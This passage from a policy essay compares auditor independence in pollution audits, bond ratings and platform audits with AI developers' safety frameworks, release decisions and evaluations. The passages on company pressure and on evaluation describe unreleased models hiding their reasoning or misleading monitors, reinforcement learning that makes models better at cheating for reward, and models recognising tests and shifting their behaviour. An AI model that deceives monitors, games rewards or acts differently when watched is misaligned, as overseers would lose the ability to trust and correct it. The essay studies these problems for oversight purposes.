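The researchers introduced the first three changes together because they had too few factories to test each alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment contributed. Auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the start, before the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus can't explain the whole improvement. Their reported readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. There was no such jump under the old system, though the timing of the bonus was not random.

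Rechecks may also have had their own effect. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately when engineers had recently rechecked one of their factories, though Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative.

A small model helps to explain why the parts might need each other. Let *r* be the future work an auditor loses by writing an honest but unwelcome report, and *k* the cost of doing the tests properly. A false report costs the auditor *L* if a recheck exposes it, which happens with probability *b*. Honesty pays when:

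*bL* > *r* + *k*

With made-up values of *k* = 20 and *L* = 120:

| Arrangement | Expected cost of lying (*bL*) | Cost of honesty (*r* + *k*) | Honesty pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses the auditor, 2% rechecks | 2.4 | 30 + 20 = 50 | No |
| Random assignment, 2% rechecks | 2.4 | 0 + 20 = 20 | No |
| Company chooses the auditor, 20% rechecks | 24 | 30 + 20 = 50 | No |
| Random assignment, 20% rechecks | 24 | 0 + 20 = 20 | Yes |

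In this example, neither random assignment nor frequent rechecks is enough alone. A randomly assigned auditor can still save money by inventing the figures if nobody checks them, and an auditor who is checked may still find it profitable to lie if they need the company's goodwill. Duflo and colleagues make the same argument in words, and add that a fixed fee must be high enough to pay for the work. One measure could suffice with different numbers, so the model helps explain why the measures were combined but doesn't prove that every one was necessary.

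### Who pays for a bond rating

A change at the rating agency Standard & Poor's offers evidence about paying reviewers. A bond rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged the investors who used its corporate bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Standard & Poor's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While Standard & Poor's charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's largely rules out explanations that would affect all bonds, such as a change in the economy.

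Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds that presented a greater conflict of interest, because the expected fee was higher or the issuer's credit was weaker. If the agency had just been correcting ratings that were too strict, the rise probably would not have followed that pattern. However, the switch to issuer payment was not random, and an issuer that pays for a rating can also threaten to take its business elsewhere. The study therefore gives good evidence that issuer payment raised ratings, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the fee from that of the issuer's power to choose the agency.

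Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings of the same companies was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Investors are useful customers for a rating agency because they lose money if a rating is wrong. Synthetic media have no equivalent group of payers. Advertisers care about what appears beside their ads, but they have little reason to pay for checks on images people make in private. A public body or a central pool could more realistically pay for audits of a generator.

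### How platforms differ from factories

The case for having someone other than the platform choose and pay the auditor is strong in principle, but a platform audit is harder to recheck than a smoke measurement, which an engineer can repeat and expect similar results. Whether a platform has properly assessed a risk is partly a matter of judgement, and even the Board's members disagreed about a single video. Rechecks would work best on things that two teams can count. The teams could repeat a sample of requests to a generator, post marked AI files to see which get labels, or time how long valid reports wait for a human. If auditors earned an accuracy bonus for judging whether risk reduction is "adequate", the bonus could reward them for agreeing with each other.

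Current audits leave a lot unchecked, even where things can be counted. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the first 19 audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

There are also far fewer companies than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and at least 34 audit firms during the experiment. Three firms did nearly all of the first DSA audits. An assigned auditor that also hopes to sell tax advice or consulting to the platform could still lose that business by reporting honestly, so *r* would not fall to zero. A regulator would have to restrict such sales and bring in more auditors, including specialists in AI models.

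The rechecks should come without warning and from ordinary accounts, because platforms can prepare for checks they expect. Factory managers can run the filters on the day of a scheduled visit, and Meta did something similar when it cleaned up the searches that Japanese officials used.

The two cases may differ most in what happens after an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories at least once, so owners had good reason to fear a bad reading. X received negative findings from FTI in 2024, rejected the recommendations, and had still faced no penalty under the risk duties by the end of 2025. Better auditors would have made little difference at X unless the Commission acted on what they found.

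### The need for cooperation

Auditors reply that they can't do their job without the company's cooperation. They need access to its systems and to staff who can explain them, and a new auditor each year would spend months learning what the previous one knew. The audit firm Forvis Mazars recommended that the first DSA audits provide only limited assurance until platforms and auditors shared an understanding of the criteria, which is reasonable for new and complicated duties.

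Auditors need time to learn a platform's systems, but that is a better argument for long appointments than for letting the platform choose its auditor. A regulator could assign an auditor for three years and forbid the platform to end the contract early. The auditor would then have time to learn the systems without having to please anyone to keep the work. Choosing the auditor doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since X chose FTI and still didn't give it the assessment of data risks. In Gujarat, where factories risked closure if they submitted no audit, owners let assigned auditors in at about the same rate as those they had hired.

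The reply is stronger where no law requires a check. Meta chose to create the Oversight Board, chooses to answer its questions, and could let it close after 2028. If the Board demanded control over Meta's generators, Meta might leave sooner. A voluntary reviewer therefore has to balance its independence against its access, as do outsiders who test AI developers' models.

Sharing the cost among several companies would ease that problem. If ten companies each paid a tenth of the Board's budget, one could leave without forcing it to close. According to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, the Board had taken steps towards working with other companies, but Meta had so far declined to move forward. A shared reviewer would still need rules to stop the companies from jointly cutting its budget, such as requiring contributions to be fixed several years ahead and paid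 into the trust at the start.

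## Applying the same checks to AI developers' safety rules

Companies that develop advanced AI models also police themselves, and on larger dangers than fake videos, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Many publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each have one. Each of the three builds its models, writes its framework, runs tests, decides whether a model has reached a danger threshold, and earns money from releasing it.

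The threshold model also applies to AI developers' safety rules, with small changes. Releasing a dangerous AI model replaces missing a violation, and delaying a safe one replaces wrongly removing content. As before, the more revenue the company expects, the more it loses by holding back.

### Five questions about three frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A question mark means the answer is unconfirmed.

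| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change a threshold? | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and a safety officer | The chief executive, with advice from an internal safety group | ? |
| Who can stop a release? | The chief executive and the safety officer | The chief executive; the board can overrule | An internal governance body |
| Which dangers have thresholds? | Chemical and biological weapons, AI sabotage, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Misuse, including manipulation; automated research and loss of control |
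| Does internal use count? | Yes, if it adds significant risk | Yes, for AI that acts against its makers' aims | Yes, on a large scale |
| What if a rival releases first? | No fixed duty to hold back | It may relax its safeguards | Its rules may depend on what others adopt (February 2025) |

No outsider has a veto under any of the three. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission. Both the board and the trust must approve a decision to go ahead if the case for it depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. That is a sensible safeguard because the argument is easy to make. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share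 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

All three companies allow for the argument about rivals. Suppose two companies could each earn 4 units by releasing similar new models. The first model released would do 10 units of harm, and the second would add only 2. A company that weighed harm equally with its own earnings would hold back if it were alone, because 10 is more than 4, but would release if its rival had gone first, because 2 is less than 4. Each company would therefore release if it believed the other was about to. If both released, they would earn 8 units between them and cause 12 units of harm.

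Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Uncertainty about competitors therefore favours release, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to judge how close they are. It makes a similar promise that applies if all its close competitors have strong safeguards. In other cases it may pause but is not required to.

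### How the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic revised its policy seven times in these two years, and Google DeepMind revised its framework three times. A revision isn't suspicious in itself, since nobody knows how to write lasting rules for a technology that changes this fast. But a revision deserves more attention when it makes an upcoming release easier.

Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025 fits that description. The company's "ASL-3" security standard no longer had to protect its models from any sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. It justified the change by saying that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons danger came mostly from many people getting unguarded access. This is plausible. Records of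 who proposed the change, and when, would show whether the reason came before the deadline.

The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

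Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, had mixed feelings about Anthropic's rewrite of its safety rules. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But they fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they note that the new risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

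Later revisions strengthened some of these checks and weakened others. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers and to request reviews. In July it reduced the group guaranteed to see the full risk report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but promised to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. Part of the contrast comes from a change in what the ratings describe, from a model after its safeguards to its capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises "stronger requirements" for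 reducing risk. A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to internal use but found that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

The same revision moved political persuasion and manipulation out of the framework and into OpenAI's terms of service. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected more generally that the framework covers only specific dangers OpenAI can name and measure. Five months later, Google DeepMind, which has similar products, made the opposite decision and announced that it was adding harmful manipulation to its own framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

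Manipulation then reappeared in a second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists four kinds of risk, including "harmful manipulation", and the EU's code of practice for AI developers names the same four. This is good evidence that a law can restore, at least on paper, something a company has dropped from its voluntary rules.

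The latest revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, added a governance section. A review called *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* approved of the revision's stricter security standard but found the governance section thin and outside accountability limited. Google DeepMind says it involves external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves most of the choice to the company.

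### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling means making two ordinary years' progress in one year. If an ordinary year made AI nine times better on some measure, a doubled year would make it 81 times better.

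Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026:

| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | The pace had risen by less than a factor of 2 |
| 22 September | No sustained doubling due to AI |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall progress |

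The September entry comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and the others come from Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The last two entries don't contradict each other, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the unredacted August report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, Anthropic was about 11 days of ordinary progress a year short of a doubling (0.03 × 365). METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. It considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. The result is close enough that Anthropic's choice of baseline could easily decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

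In July, Anthropic narrowed the definition so that AI tools that merely kept progress from slowing would not count. In November, it said it had met even the narrower version, which a company that simply moved its thresholds out of reach would not have done.

Anthropic had mixed interests when it made the declaration, which appeared in the prospectus for its share sale nine days before trading began. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Admitting a danger could frighten investors, but concealing it could get the company sued. The same fact could also attract investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to win by having AI improve AI. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public while telling investors that self-improvement is the company's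 advantage (Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026)).

It is unclear how much outside checking the declaration requires. Anthropic must commission a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold. If no single model has crossed it, the company could argue that this duty does not yet apply, though the trust can still ask for a review. Outsiders also can't test the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

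### One release: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser ones and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair summarises the tests:

| Danger | Anthropic's conclusion | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but not replace rare experts | ? |
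| Automating AI research | Low risk | METR |
| Acting against its makers' aims | Low risk, previously "very low" | ? |
| Hacking | The strongest model it had released | ? |

METR (2026) describes its part in unusual detail. METR had 10 business days of access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface and could see the model's written reasoning. It ran a small number of tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model efficiently. But its assessment relied mainly on background knowledge and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay METR. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

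METR relied on Anthropic's information partly because METR's own tests were becoming too easy. In June, after running 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5, METR (2026) still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. An outsider in this position can confirm that a model is capable, but needs the company's help to show that it is not capable enough to be dangerous. In a platform audit, by contrast, anyone can produce evidence without the company's help, such as a record of one deepfake left up for a month.

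The lack of a fee removes one reason for leniency, but METR still needs access, which Anthropic can withdraw. In the model of auditors' incentives, the risk of losing access gives auditors another reason to be less honest. METR's public criticism of the August risk report shows that it is willing to disagree despite this risk, but one disagreement is not enough to tell how many others a reviewer has softened to keep its access.

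Anthropic made the decision to release the model, and under its policy the Responsible Scaling Officer approves such decisions. It had recently raised its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models because of incidents during hacking tests, but released this model anyway. It also kept filters that it knew would block some harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. So there is evidence that Anthropic was cautious, even though it was judging itself. METR did not contradict the conclusion on research.

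Timing was also a problem with the next model, Mythos 5.2. The observations in METR (2026) date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A better summary would also list what changed between the snapshot and the released model.

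Mowshowitz was harsher about Anthropic's own account of that release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the heading of the section on automated research begins "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic's declaration the day after the release makes the complaint understandable, though the company had at least called its assessment of the model uncertain.

### Pressure inside the companies

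*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave their monitors a false account of it. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

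The sources are unnamed, like those in the Washington Post's investigation of Grok, but there are many of them, from two rival companies. Employees who own shares could lose money if a release is delayed, which makes their warnings more credible than a competitor's.

Other staff have spoken openly. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. A former employee can tell a regulator which documents to ask for, though a resignation doesn't prove that a particular release was unsafe.

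Most of the public pressure from staff is more moderate. In an open letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and cited delays in training a recent model while it improved security. On 30 November it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

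The pause is better evidence than a promise because the company gives up income. It also shows that a company can act alone on releases, although Anthropic had argued that stopping alone would mostly hand the lead to others (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). But a pause in general release doesn't necessarily stop training or internal use, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The threshold Anthropic says it has met concerns that internal research, so outsiders should also ask whether internal use has slowed.

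Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers some unreleased models. It describes a review process before internal use and includes Claude's review of the assessment of its own risks. Claude's review may catch errors, but it is not independent.

### Who picks the measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gave each word that actually came next a probability *p*, then over *N* words:

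perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*), where *n* = *N*

A model that gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the square root of 2 × 8. On average, it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain figure until their developers had shown adequate safeguards.

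Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate on the same text. A regulator using it would also not have to decide what counts as intelligence.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This method trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for completing tasks. It can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Mills also reports that models trained this way become better at cheating for a higher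 reward, so the limit might encourage the riskier kind of training.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so neither is a neutral judge of a limit that would bind both. Researchers could easily test this dispute by measuring perplexity and performance on difficult tasks at several stages of reinforcement learning. If task scores rise while perplexity stays flat, Kaplan is right about the main point, whatever Anthropic's motive. An agreement could use several measures and let an outside body replace any that companies had learned to game.

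Anthropic has the same conflict of interest when it judges its own safety measures. In February it set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public "bug bounty" programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company ran the comparison, judged the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the list. The test was reasonable because it compared the system with real outsiders, but Anthropic still decided which findings counted as more substantial.

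### What the law requires, and who would check

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes parts of the voluntary system mandatory. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against staff who warn of grave dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

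These laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its published rules, but the company still writes them, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, or about $1 million every 67 minutes. Bad publicity would probably cost the company more than the fine.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for more outside testing. A company that signs the safety part agrees to let independent evaluators test its most advanced models. The company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The exceptions are reasonable while there are few evaluators,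 but they give companies little reason to help create more.

Anthropic wants some of this in US law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 30 November 2026), adds "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could see internal models between releases, which 10 days of outside access does not allow.

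A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, was weaker in some respects. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic then called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

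A licence would help exclude unqualified evaluators and give the others something to lose, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were certified, and many still filed false reports. Anthropic's policy forbids reviewers to have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them, but the company still selects them. A law could give that choice to a public body and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

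### Where the comparison fails

Anyone can upload a marked video to Instagram and see whether it gets a label, but outsiders need a developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model. Even with permission, the model may recognise the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signs of this recognition appeared to shape one of the model's choices, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Its main criticism is that Anthropic gives little estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Meta staff had to find out which searches Japanese officials were running before they could clean up the results, whereas an AI model may be able to detect a test and adjust its behaviour by itself.

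Past results are also much less informative. Researchers counted millions of Grok's pictures, but the worst harms described in the safety frameworks have not happened. If developers made 30 major releases that each carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, there would be a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) that all 30 would pass without one. Such a record wouldn't rule out a risk slightly below 10% per release, which hardly anyone would accept. Because new models are more capable than old ones, even a longer record would be a poor guide to the next release.

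AI developers have more reason of their own to prevent a catastrophe than Facebook has to prevent scams, because a catastrophe could destroy the company and hurt its staff and their families, whereas a scam on Facebook mostly hurts other people. In the threshold model, *c*, the company's own cost, is closer to *h*, the harm to others. But a company can't lose more than it has. If it is worth 1 and the disaster costs society 10, its owners bear at most a tenth of the loss as owners, though they might suffer in other ways. A company that expects a rival to cause the disaster anyway has even less financial reason to wait.

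Money may not be the strongest influence. Amodei argues that a careful company at the front can lead the rest of the industry to adopt better practices, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Someone who believes this has a moral as well as a commercial reason to release a model. Checking only for greed would miss the bias this belief can create, so the reviewer should examine the decision rather than the character of the people who made it.

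### A checklist

For platforms and AI developers alike, an outsider can start with these checks:

- List everything the company makes, and see whether its rules and risk reports cover each item. X left Grok out of three annual reports.
- Look for limits on what safety work may cost. Meta set one for the team that vetted suspicious advertisers.
- Keep dated copies of the rules, and note what the company was about to launch when it changed them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first released a model under it.
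- Compare the most visible service with the least visible. X restricted Grok's public account while the app stayed more permissive, and a pause in releasing AI models may leave internal use untouched.
- Run the same test on the company's own output and a rival's, with more than one neutral comparison. Google looked lenient towards its own AI images next to LinkedIn and strict next to Pinterest.
- Find out who chose the measure and who can change it. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research twice in 2026 before declaring it met.
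- Ask who selects the reviewer, who can end the reviewer's access, and whether anyone repeats the tests. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly after a change in these arrangements and in their pay.
- Follow a bad finding to its consequences. X rejected its auditor's recommendations and changed auditors, while the threat of large fines in Taiwan made Meta comply quickly.
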